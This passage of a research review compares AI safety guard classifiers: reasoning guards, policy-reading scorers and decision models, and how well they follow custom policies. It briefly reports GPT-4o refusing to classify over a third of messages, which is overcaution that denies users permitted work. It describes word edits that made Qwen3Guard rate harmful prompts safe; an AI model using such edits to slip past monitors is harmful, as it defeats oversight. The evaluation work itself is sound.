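*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, illustrates custom policies with the message "I want to see blood." The policy in that example states that the user is in a game where violence is allowed, so the correct verdict is safe. The table below compares a fuller version of that policy with one for a school study app. The policies and chains of reasoning in the table are invented.

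| | Violent fantasy game | Study app for ages 11 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Players may ask for violence against characters in the game. Flag threats against real people. | Flag requests for graphic injury and any sign that a pupil may hurt someone. Allow questions about biology and medicine. |
| Reasoning | The player wants a bloodier scene. The policy allows violence against characters. The message doesn't mention a real person, so the rule on threats doesn't apply. | The pupil might want gory material or might want to hurt someone, and the policy covers both. Nothing in the message suggests a biology lesson, so the exception doesn't apply. |
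| Verdict | Safe | Unsafe |

The study app's guard has to check whether the exception for biology applies. It would apply if the pupil had written "We're using microscopes today, and I want to see blood," and the verdict could change. A direct-label classifier that was given neither policy would score the original message the same in both places. The study app could lower its threshold, but it would then also block more history questions about battles.

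Suppose the game's operator decides to ban graphic injury for players under 16. It can add that rule to the policy the same day. The guard's reasoning should then show that the verdict depends on the player's age, which isn't in the message. A developer who reads this will know to send the player's age with each message.

Most of the difference between the two verdicts comes from reading the policy. A guard that read the same policy but returned only a score might also reach both verdicts. To find out what the written reasoning adds, researchers have to compare two guards that differ only in whether they write it.

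### How much data and reasoning a guard needs

Sreedhar and colleagues compared the two approaches by training two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's training set, one to output only labels and one to reason first. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote the example reasoning from instructions that included the correct labels. The team read 100 of its reasoning traces and found repetition, rambling and references to the labels, which it had been told not to mention. They used text patterns and a language model to filter out bad traces, then generated replacements.

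They tested the guards on standard safety benchmarks and on two sets with custom policies. DynaGuardrail has general safety rules and rules against financial advice, tax advice and tampering with a chatbot's instructions. CoSA has five settings, such as a game and a film production, where material that most policies forbid may be acceptable. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over four runs.

| Training | Standard tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
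|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, all examples | 83.2% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Full reasoning, all examples | 84.1% | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 84.2% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| Full reasoning, 500 examples | 82.8% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| One-sentence reasoning | 84.1% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| Both modes, reasoning off | 84.7% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| Both modes, reasoning on | 84.6% | 87.0% | 86.5% |

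The reasoning guard scored as well with 5,000 training examples, about 6% of the training set, as it did with the full set. When the team drew four random samples of each size, average F1 on the standard tests rose from 74.6% with 500 examples to 78.0% with 1,000, 82.8% with 2,500 and 84.0% with 5,000. The 500-example model in the table scores much higher than 74.6% because it trained for 50 passes over its examples instead of the usual five.

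These results are encouraging for an operator who can label 5,000 messages but not 87,000. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning guards need far less data than label-only ones, but they didn't train a label-only model on 5,000 examples. Label-only guards may also stop improving with more data early on, as Na's encoder did.

The variety of the training data may matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues report GuardReasoner's performance after its first training stage on different amounts of data, which match what remains when one of the smaller datasets is left out. Leaving out BeaverTails lowered the largest model's F1 on prompts by 2.5 points, while leaving out Aegis or ToxicChat lowered it by less than 0.3 points.

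The effect of shorter reasoning depended on the policy. DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning traces averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. The team had DeepSeek-R1 condense them to between one and ten sentences and trained a model on each version. On the standard tests, a single sentence of about 15 tokens worked as well as the full reasoning. On CoSA, the one-sentence model scored 4.5 points lower, which fits the idea that a guard needs to reason at greater length when a policy contradicts what it learned in training.

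Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model that can give a verdict with or without writing out its reasoning first. Half of its training examples included reasoning, and a tag in the prompt sets the mode. On the standard tests, the model did equally well in both modes and beat the one trained on labels alone, so the gain there seems to have come from training on reasoning rather than from writing it out for each message. On CoSA, turning the reasoning on raised F1 by 3.3 points. The team suggests leaving it off for a familiar policy and turning it on for a new one.

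CoSA provides the study's best evidence that reasoning helps a guard apply custom policies. The guard with full reasoning beat the label-only guard by 6.4 points overall and by 14.5 in the game setting, where F1 rose from 72.0% to 86.5%. The reasoning guard's CoSA score had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, so this variation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the settings seem to contain few test messages. Scores in one of them jump between 94.4%, 97.3% and 100%, as they would if the models differed by only one or two mistakes.

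On DynaGuardrail, reasoning added only half a point. The original WildGuard model, which can't take a written policy as input, scored 60.4%. The label-only Llama guard scored 87.1%, so a model can do well on these policies without writing out its reasoning.

The benefit for custom policies also nearly disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google. Reasoning raised its average on the standard tests from 80.7% to 83.0%, but on custom policies only from 83.1% to 83.4%. On the policy against tax advice, its F1 fell from 87.4% to 74.5%. Sreedhar and colleagues describe the Gemma results as confirming the pattern they found with Llama, but there is little support for that in the custom policy results.

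Training on varied rules may help more. The team added 1,080 conversations to the training data of the 5,000-example model, each with its own instructions about which topics were allowed. The model's CoSA score rose from 86.2% to 90.9%. The team didn't give a label-only model the same extra data, so this result doesn't show whether the improvement requires reasoning.

### A record that people can check

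Liu and colleagues tested whether GuardReasoner's explanations can help people find labelling mistakes in a dataset. They took cases where the guard disagreed with the original label and showed three annotators its prediction and explanation. The annotators relabelled the cases with an agreement rate of 93.8%, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Under the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner model's average F1 rose from 84.1% to 91.0%.

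That increase is weak evidence of the explanations' quality. The annotators reviewed only cases that had counted as errors by GuardReasoner, so any label they changed could only improve its score. They also saw the guard's argument before deciding, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could have swayed them, and no comparison group judged the same cases without seeing the argument. Liu and colleagues call human agreement a "crude proxy" for explainability and say that a proper study would need more time and people.

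Reading a classifier's reasoning can still reveal problems that the label alone doesn't show. One of Zheng and colleagues' examples is a prompt asking for the home address of Clark Kent (Superman). With WildGuardTest's categories in its instructions, RSafe's reasoning identified him as a fictional character, but RSafe still flagged the request as a violation of an individual's privacy. WildGuardTest also labels the prompt as harmful, so the benchmark counts this answer as correct. The explanation shows that the guard applied a privacy rule to a fictional character, and an operator could fix this by adding a sentence about fictional characters to the policy.

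The record is useful for this kind of repair only if it reflects how the guard reached its verdict. OpenAI avoided training gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought directly so that developers could better understand how the model reasons. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can still contain invented material, including statements that don't match the developer's policy.

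## Designs that use text in the input or in training but output only a score

A guard can take a written policy and a message as input and output only a score. Developers can also train a guard on written reasoning and have it skip the reasoning when deployed. Both designs try to keep the benefits that supporters attribute to reasoning guards, such as rules that an operator can edit, without making users wait for an explanation.

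A policy-reading scorer is a guard that takes a policy as input but returns only a label or a score. Llama Guard was an early attempt, with the list of forbidden categories included in its input. But putting a policy in the input doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. If every training example follows the same hate speech policy, a model can get the labels right by learning what hateful posts look like, without using the policy.

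### Training on policies that contradict each other

In *CoPE* (2025), Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues describe a way to remove that shortcut. CoPE is a 9-billion-parameter model from Zentropi, which makes content-moderation tools. It takes any written policy and a piece of text, and outputs a single 0 or 1 to indicate whether the text complies.

Its training data contains the same texts many times, with different policies and often with opposite labels. One hate speech policy might ban even subtle slights against a long list of groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A rude joke about a nationality breaks the first policy and complies with the second. A model that ignores the policy has to give the joke the same probability p of being a violation both times, so its average loss on the two examples is

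L = −½ [log p + log(1 − p)].

This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.69 and the verdict is right only half the time. A model that uses the policy can bring both losses close to zero. How much training rewards using the policy depends on how often the policies disagree. If nine out of ten policies gave the joke the same label, a model could ignore them all and still be right 90% of the time.

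Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore wrote policies across a wide range of strictness. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, they started with a moderate policy and made four variants, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they then made three to five further variants of each with smaller changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. The wording otherwise stayed the same, so the model had to respond to a small edit that changed the label.

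Vague policies would bring the shortcut back. A ban on "offensive content about protected groups" lets a model rely on its general sense of what is offensive. To find and fix vague wording, the team used a process they call binocular labelling:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that uses GPT-4 and reasons in writing, labels the same texts under both versions.
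3. People review the texts that received different labels and clarify the wording that caused the disagreement.
4. The team repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

So although CoPE doesn't write any reasoning, most of its training labels started out as the verdicts of a system that does.

The team held back some texts and policy variants for the evaluation. This table gives F1 scores. ShieldGemma has no result for toxic speech because its categories don't cover it.

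| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 80% | 73% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% | 82% | 74% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | – | 49% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 85% | 64% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 78% | 70% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 52% | 50% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a far larger model, on every test. The gap was largest on harassment, where GPT-4o had no false positives but caught only 17% of violations. However, the CoPE team wrote the policies and produced the labels for every test except Ethos, a public hate speech dataset. On Ethos, CoPE only tied with GPT-4o at 84%, and Llama Guard 3, which applies its own fixed categories, scored 83%.

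The held-back policies were also variants of ones CoPE had trained on, so the results don't show how it would handle a new subject, such as fake reviews. The paper mentions tests on violent threats and drug sales but doesn't give the scores. It also doesn't compare CoPE with a reasoning guard, so it's unclear whether written reasoning would have improved the verdicts.

CoPE's training requires policies that different people apply in the same way. The team left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what an author intended. This would exclude a policy that allows questions about explosives only from people who are really making a film. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English. They also list CoPE's lack of explanations as a weakness and suggest adding explanations to the training data so that a future version can give them.

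### Turning a policy into a yes-or-no question

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard, built on Mistral's Ministral model, that takes a question instead of a full policy. Its input has three parts: an instruction, such as to be strict with borderline cases; a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?"; and the text or image to check. The model converts its scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token into a probability.

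This format let the team combine many public datasets that define harm differently, because each dataset's categories could be turned into questions. The training set has about 54.1 million examples. As with CoPE, the same content appears with opposite labels. For example, a message urging someone to burn down a house while people sleep is labelled "yes" for encouraging physical violence and "no" for a neighbouring category. For 4.4 million of the examples, a language model rewrote a harmless text to show one kind of harm but not a closely related one, then wrote a question about each kind of harm.

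The Shieldstral team tested whether the model could adapt to new rules by building a separate set of 52 narrow categories with different names and boundaries. Each question comes with texts that match it and texts that show a related harm. For example, the correct answer for a text about a kidnapping is labeled "no" when the question is "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" A guard that simply detects harm would answer "yes" and be marked wrong. Some people might also answer "yes", since kidnapping usually involves force. Language models generated and checked the test texts, so other labels may be debatable too.

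Shieldstral's F1 on this test was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before answering. Calvi and colleagues attribute the larger model's lead to its reasoning, its size and the more detailed policies in its instructions, but the test can't separate these causes. On standard text benchmarks, the two models tied at 84.9%.

On a similar validation set, a version trained only on public data scored 61.1%, and adding the specially generated examples raised this to 84.4%. Merging that model with two others raised it to 88.7%. About 62% of the validation examples are violations, judging by the accuracy of a model that never flagged anything, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 77%. That is well above the 61.1% that Calvi and colleagues present as evidence that public data alone teaches a model to handle unseen policies.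 The public-data version was correct in 91% of its flags, but it missed more than half of the violations.

An operator can give Shieldstral a full policy instead of a short question. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the policy goes in the instruction field and the model scores each type of harm separately. The post gets the label with the highest score, or counts as safe if no score reaches 0.5.

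### Many questions in one pass

In autumn 2026, several companies released general-purpose models that return scores instead of text. The first was Jev, which TypeSafe AI launched on September 15. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that it accepts a document and as many questions as fit in its input, and answers the questions in parallel. Each answer can be yes or no, a choice from a list, or a position on a described scale, and comes with probabilities. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, but Willison prefers "decision model".

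Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows the output for a customer's complaint about a failed payment. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle it, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. A safety team could score a rubric this way. For the question about blowing up a fake hospital for a film, the team could ask whether the user names a real target, whether the message asks for a working explosive, and whether the setting is fictional, then write its own rule for combining the three scores. The results would depend on how well the team worded each rubric question.

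Other companies soon followed with their own models. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced PolicyLM-1.7B, a small model that reads an operator's policy and scores several categories at once. A week later, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reported on Microsoft's competitor to Jev. Zentropi released CoPE-B-S1, a decision model for safety work, on October 22.

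Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes how answers can contaminate each other when a model is asked several questions together. Suppose a guard checks a message for hate, harassment, threats and self-harm, in that order. If the model reads from left to right, the wording of the hate and harassment questions can affect the score for threats. A message that is clearly harassment might then get a higher score for threats than it would if the threats question were asked alone. Running the model once for each question avoids this, but 20 policies then need 20 runs.

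Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to answer each question independently when it receives several together. The company still suggests asking low-confidence questions again on their own before taking a sensitive action. An operator could measure how much combining the questions affects the answers by scoring a sample of messages both ways and counting how many verdicts change.

### Measuring whether a model follows the rules it is given

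Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no benchmark measured how "steerable" a classifier was, and hoped other researchers would create one. Zentropi later built its own policy-steerability benchmark, which it describes as measuring how well a model follows the user's rules. This differs from ordinary accuracy. A guard that always flags swearing could be perfectly accurate for a children's site but nearly useless for an adult gaming forum, because its verdicts don't change when the policy does.

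CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766 on the benchmark, up from 0.634 for its predecessor, CoPE-B-A4B. Zentropi attributes the improvement to training on more areas of safety. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) gives scores for other models.

| Model | Steerability score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.634 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 |
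| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.045 |

Llama Guard 4 scores close to zero because it judges everything by the categories it learned in training, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* notes. The other scores suggest that a small specialised model can follow policies about as well as a large general one. But Zentropi built the benchmark, and it also trained CoPE, the model that came second, and sells access to it. The benchmark may resemble CoPE's training policies in subject or format, which would favour CoPE. The comparison also leaves out gpt-oss-safeguard, the most obvious reasoning guard to test, although it includes the model OpenAI built it from.

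A decision model can also apply preferences that the operator never asked for. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) used 496 matched pairs of requests to test decision models built on Alibaba's Qwen. On a 100-point scale of how much a request deserves restriction, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points higher than similar requests about other places. OpenAI's decision model showed almost no difference. Leybovich's company, Hirundo, offers a correction for the bias, so it has an interest in finding one. Still, an operator can run the same kind of test on any model that returns a score, by changing one detail in a message and comparing the results.

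### Reasoning only during training

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy fixed and uses written reasoning in training. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to output three labels in order: the user's intent (normal, risky or an attack), the category of harm, and whether the content is safe. For the film question, the right output would be normal intent, no category of harm and "safe". Because the intent comes first, the model can use it to choose the other two labels, so the output works a little like a very short chain of thought.

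The team collected about 1.9 million examples from existing datasets and had another language model, GLM-5.1, write reasoning and labels for them. If GLM-5.1's label differed from the original safety label, the model labeled the example three more times. If all three attempts gave the same label, an expert checked the new label; if they were split, the example was labeled "borderline". Filtering and balancing left 811,897 examples for training.

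After an initial round of training, the team had DT-Guard answer each training example three times. They used the examples it always got wrong in another round of training with written reasoning. For examples it sometimes got right, they paired correct and incorrect answers and trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, as GuardReasoner's developers did. Once deployed, DT-Guard outputs only the three labels.

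The table gives the average F1 for each version on ten sets of prompts and seven sets of replies. No version wrote out its reasoning during these tests.

| Training | Prompts | Replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category and safety labels | 85.5% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Intent labels added | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Intent labels, reasoning in every example | 83.1% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Intent labels, reasoning in half | 84.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
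| Intent labels, reasoning in all borderline examples and half the rest | 85.9% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Extra training on consistent failures | 86.5% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| Preference training | 88.6% | 87.0% | 87.8% |

The final version beat Qwen3Guard, which averaged 85.8%, and the reasoning guard YuFeng-XGuard, which averaged 84.5%. Both of those models have 8 billion parameters. Liu, Miao and colleagues conclude that a guard can learn reasoning in training and apply it without writing it out.

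The team's comparisons give only limited support for this. Including reasoning in every example lowered the average by 2.8 points, which the team attributes to the difference between the training format and the format in use. The selective version beat the one with no reasoning by just 0.4 points, and results on individual test sets changed much more, with F1 rising from 66.5% to 72.3% on ToxicChat but falling from 79.8% to 70.2% on Sorry-Bench. Most of DT-Guard's improvement came from the last two stages. The team didn't try those stages on a guard trained only on labels, so the gains may come from the focus on difficult examples rather than from the reasoning.

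Sreedhar and colleagues trained their guard on a similar mixture, and it beat a label-only version even with its reasoning turned off, whereas DT-Guard's half-and-half version lost 1.6 points. The mode tag in Sreedhar and colleagues' prompts may have helped their model keep the two formats apart, but the studies also used different models and data.

Other guardrails replace written reasoning with extra computation inside the model. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes CoLaGuard, which trains on written rationales, then learns to compress them into hidden steps made of internal vectors instead of words. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), also reasons in hidden steps, and returns a label with a few phrases of evidence. On request, a second component turns the hidden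 steps into a readable explanation. The guard doesn't use that explanation to reach its verdict, so someone would have to check whether it matches the original computation.

### Asking which label better explains the text

LLaDA-Guard, the guard that Lek and colleagues built, uses text in yet another way, by comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a message. When it checks a reply, the user's prompt stays visible while the guard hides and predicts words in the reply. It flags the reply if

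log p(reply | prompt, unsafe) − log p(reply | prompt, safe) > 0.

When it checks a prompt, it applies the same rule without the extra context.

The model can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from a sample. It hides about 15% of the tokens, adds up the log probabilities it gives the original tokens in those positions, and scales the total to the length of the text. Suppose it hides three tokens of a 20-token message. If their log probabilities add up to −6.0 under "unsafe" and −6.3 under "safe", multiplying by 20/3 gives −40 and −42. The difference is 2, so the guard flags the message. Since a few tokens can have a large effect, LLaDA-Guard repeats this with three different selections and averages the results. That takes six evaluations of the text, three for each label, while a typical direct-label classifier needs one.

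Training used 40,000 examples and a loss with two parts. One part rewards the model for scoring the correct label higher than the wrong one, much like the loss for an ordinary classifier. The other rewards it for predicting the hidden words when it is given the correct label.

The table compares LLaDA-Guard with three other guards. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) are averages over six test sets. Calibration error is the average gap between a guard's confidence and how often it is right. The last column shows results on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

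| Guard | F1 | AUPRC | Calibration error | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9% | 0.927 | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 0.927 | 10.9% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 0.941 | 13.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1% | 0.873 | 9.5% | 5.2% |

LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard in F1 is too small to matter, and Qwen3Guard is better at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones. LLaDA-Guard's clearest advantage is its more reliable probabilities. It also raises far fewer false alarms on PHTest than the two guards closest to it in accuracy, though Llama Guard 3 raises even fewer.

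Lek and colleagues also tested whether a harmful prompt makes a guard flag a harmless reply. They paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompts raised the share of flagged replies by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. Two ordinary classifiers, ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, showed almost no increase because they use separate instructions for prompts and replies. Developers can therefore fix this problem without using a model that predicts hidden words.

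To measure what the method adds, the team had the same trained model predict the verdict directly, which lowered F1 by about four points on average across five test sets. That comparison favours LLaDA-Guard because the model was trained to predict the message, not the verdict. A fairer test would train a second copy of the base model on the same examples to predict the verdict directly.

LLaDA-Guard can also show which words raised its score, without writing an explanation. It hides each word in turn and measures how much the score falls. Lek and colleagues tested this by replacing the words with the largest effect and checking whether Qwen3Guard classified the new prompt as safe. With the largest number of edits they allowed, it did so for 60.7% of prompts, compared with 52.1% when they chose the words using WildGuard's attention. In one case, a request for the best ways to cause the end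 of the world became a request for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe.

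## Does written reasoning make the verdicts more accurate?

The best-known evidence that reasoning helps is GuardReasoner's performance on 13 public test sets. They cover three tasks: recognising harmful prompts, harmful replies and chatbot refusals. Liu and colleagues compared 20 systems, and the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner had the highest average F1. This table shows some of the systems.

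| System | Reasons in writing first | Prompts | Replies | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | yes | 81.1% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | yes | 77.7% | 79.1% | 88.5% | 81.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | no | 78.0% | 78.0% | 89.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4 | yes | 76.9% | 72.4% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4 | no | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 78.0% | 74.5% | 83.4% | 78.6% |
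| GPT-4o | no | 70.0% | 69.4% | 81.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | no | 68.5% | 65.0% | 56.3% | 63.3% |

GuardReasoner 8B beat WildGuard, the best label-only guard, by 2.1 points, while GuardReasoner 1B scored slightly below WildGuard. GuardReasoner 8B also beat Llama Guard 3 by almost 21 points, even though both models started from Llama 3.1 8B. But refusal detection makes up a third of the average score, and Llama Guard 3 has no label for refusals.

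Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4o's average by 4.9 points but GPT-4's by only 0.3. When a chatbot refused to classify a message, Liu and colleagues counted the refusal as a "harmful" verdict, and GPT-4o refused more than a third of the time. Some of GPT-4o's improvement could therefore come from refusing less often when asked to reason.

### What else differs between the guards

WildGuard started from a different base model, Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner on WildGuard's training data plus three other datasets, then trained it again on difficult cases. Any of these differences could have raised GuardReasoner's score, even without the reasoning.

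On prompts, GuardReasoner's whole lead over WildGuard comes from ToxicChat, where it scored 78.8% against 70.8%. ToxicChat makes up 41% of the test prompts, so this gap adds about 3.3 points to the weighted average, slightly more than the total lead of 3.1. On the OpenAI moderation set, the two guards scored 72.0% and 72.1%. The extra training data also seems to matter. Without BeaverTails, the model from GuardReasoner's first training stage scored 77.8% on prompts, about the same as WildGuard, although it still wrote out its reasoning.

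Liu and colleagues also trained label-only versions of their own models, which allow a fairer comparison. The table gives average F1 across the three tasks.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard's data | 74.3% | 73.6% | 78.9% |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.7% | 72.7% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning, all four datasets | 81.0% | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning, then preference training | 82.0% | 82.6% | 84.0% |

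With all four datasets, reasoning appears to add between 6 and 16 points. However, the label-only 8B model got 11 points worse when it received more data, mostly because its F1 on refusals fell from 87.7% to 56.6%, and it ended up behind the 1B model. WildGuard, another label-only guard, scored 82.0%, while Liu and colleagues' 8B model scored only 78.9% after training on the same data. Their label-only models probably had a training problem, which would make reasoning look more useful than it is.

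### The LeanGuard experiment

Na repeated the comparison with GuardReasoner's public training set, in which each of the 127,465 examples has both labels and a reasoning trace. Na trained one copy of a base model to write the trace and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. Both training runs used the same data, optimiser and schedule, and made one pass through the examples. Na repeated the training of each version with three different random seeds and tested the results on the 13 test sets that Liu and colleagues had used.

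| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35% | 81.42% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97% | 80.02% |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90% |

Reasoning made no measurable difference to the Llama model's score. The label-only version scored 6.7 points higher than the equivalent model in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which supports the suspicion that theirs was poorly trained. The training settings may explain the difference. Na updated the model about 8,000 times, using batches of 16 examples, while GuardReasoner's first stage made only about 1,000 updates, using batches of 384. If Liu and colleagues trained their label-only models in the same way, those models were updated relatively few times and learned from only about 20 output tokens per example, compared with more than 250 for the reasoning models.

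T5-base scored seven points lower when it had to write out its reasoning. Na suggests exposure bias as the cause. During training, the model continues from correct reasoning in the dataset, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. T5-base is a small, old model, and Na treats this result only as supporting evidence.

The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. Na reports standard deviations of up to 0.4 points between runs, so with three runs per version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is up to about 0.9 points. A single pass through the data may also be too little for a model to learn to reason well. The released GuardReasoner-1B, which had three passes plus preference training, scored 82.05% in Na's tests, 0.63 points above the label-only Llama, but Na didn't give the label-only version the same extra training.

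The ModernBERT encoder, which Na released as LeanGuard, also beat GuardReasoner-1B on average and matched or beat it on 9 of the 13 test sets. This shows that a small classifier can be accurate enough without reasoning, but not that reasoning is useless, because ModernBERT is newer and was pretrained differently. Na acknowledges this and bases the main claim on the Llama comparison.

Na concludes that the result holds at 3 billion parameters as well as 1 billion, but the experiment included no label-only 3B model. Na only compared GuardReasoner-3B's published score of 82.50% with LeanGuard's. Na's main results table also wrongly lists WildGuard as a reasoning guard. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on guards with hidden reasoning, correctly groups it with guards that predict labels directly, so WildGuard's score of 81.96% is further evidence that label-only guards can score about as well as reasoning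 guards.

LeanGuard still scored 82.16% when Na corrupted 10% of its training labels, slightly better than GuardReasoner-1B trained on the original labels. With a quarter of the training data, it came within about 0.6 points of GuardReasoner-1B. Na didn't run either test on a reasoning guard, so the results don't show that reasoning guards cope worse with corrupted labels or less training data.

Na also tried several standard training methods on the encoder. Training for longer raised F1 by about half a point, to 83.37%. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, gave 82.88%, and a loss function designed for noisy labels gave 81.83%. The gain from longer training was similar to the most that reasoning could have added to the Llama model.

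The result applies to small models trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning traces, and to short messages judged under fixed categories. A large model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning might gain more accuracy from reasoning. *Reasoning's Razor*, a 2025 study from Apple, found higher accuracy with reasoning, but lower recall at strict thresholds.

### OpenAI's results

gpt-oss-safeguard is a much larger reasoning guard, and it follows whatever policy it receives. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares it with OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking, and the gpt-oss models from which OpenAI built it. The last column gives the share of messages that a model classified correctly under every policy in its instructions.

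| Model | OpenAI moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | All policies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |

Training for moderation raised F1 by 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public test sets and allowed the 20-billion-parameter guard to beat gpt-5-thinking on one of them. But OpenAI's table includes only models that reason in writing, so it can't show whether a well-trained direct-label classifier would do better.

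The last column seems to separate the models much more clearly than the public test sets do. Part of this comes from the scoring. If each message had ten policies and a model's mistakes on them were independent, a model that gets 92.6% of individual decisions right would get all ten right about 46% of the time, and one that gets 89.4% right would do so about 33% of the time. A three-point gap would become a gap of nearly 14 points. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each message had, so it's unclear how much harder this test is.

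### Independent comparisons

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open guards on 79,331 texts. At first sight, the reasoning guards seem to have done very badly.

| Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 51.1% | 74.0% | 60.4% |
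| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 46.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 24.9% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| Flagging every text | 100% | 54.7% | 70.7% |

In this test, Harsh and colleagues gave GuardReasoner a simplified prompt that asked for a one-word answer, so its score reflects how it performs without the reasoning it was trained to do. gpt-oss-safeguard returned a rationale with its label. MD-Judge, which came fourth for recall, also returned one, according to the paper's appendix.

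The labels are also a problem. About 85% of the texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text with scores from Google's Perspective API. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if its highest toxicity score was above 0.5, so the benchmark mostly measures agreement with Perspective, an older direct-label classifier. Each score averages the toxicity of a prompt and of the text that follows it, but the benchmark tests guards on the prompt only, so the words that led to an unsafe label may be missing from the guard's input.

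The last row of the table gives the scores for flagging every text, calculated from the benchmark's share of unsafe texts. This would beat eight of the 14 guards on F1 and all of them on recall, so Harsh and colleagues' ranking by recall means little. Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on counting its "controversial" label as unsafe. If that label counts as safe, the model's recall falls to 46.8%.

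For *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) built a dataset with 106 detailed categories and trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on it. Their model's macro F1 was 83.2%, compared with 64% for OpenAI's moderation model and 61% for Llama Guard. Neither of the other two had trained on GuardEval's categories, so the comparison shows the value of training data that matches the test and provides little evidence about whether written reasoning improves accuracy.

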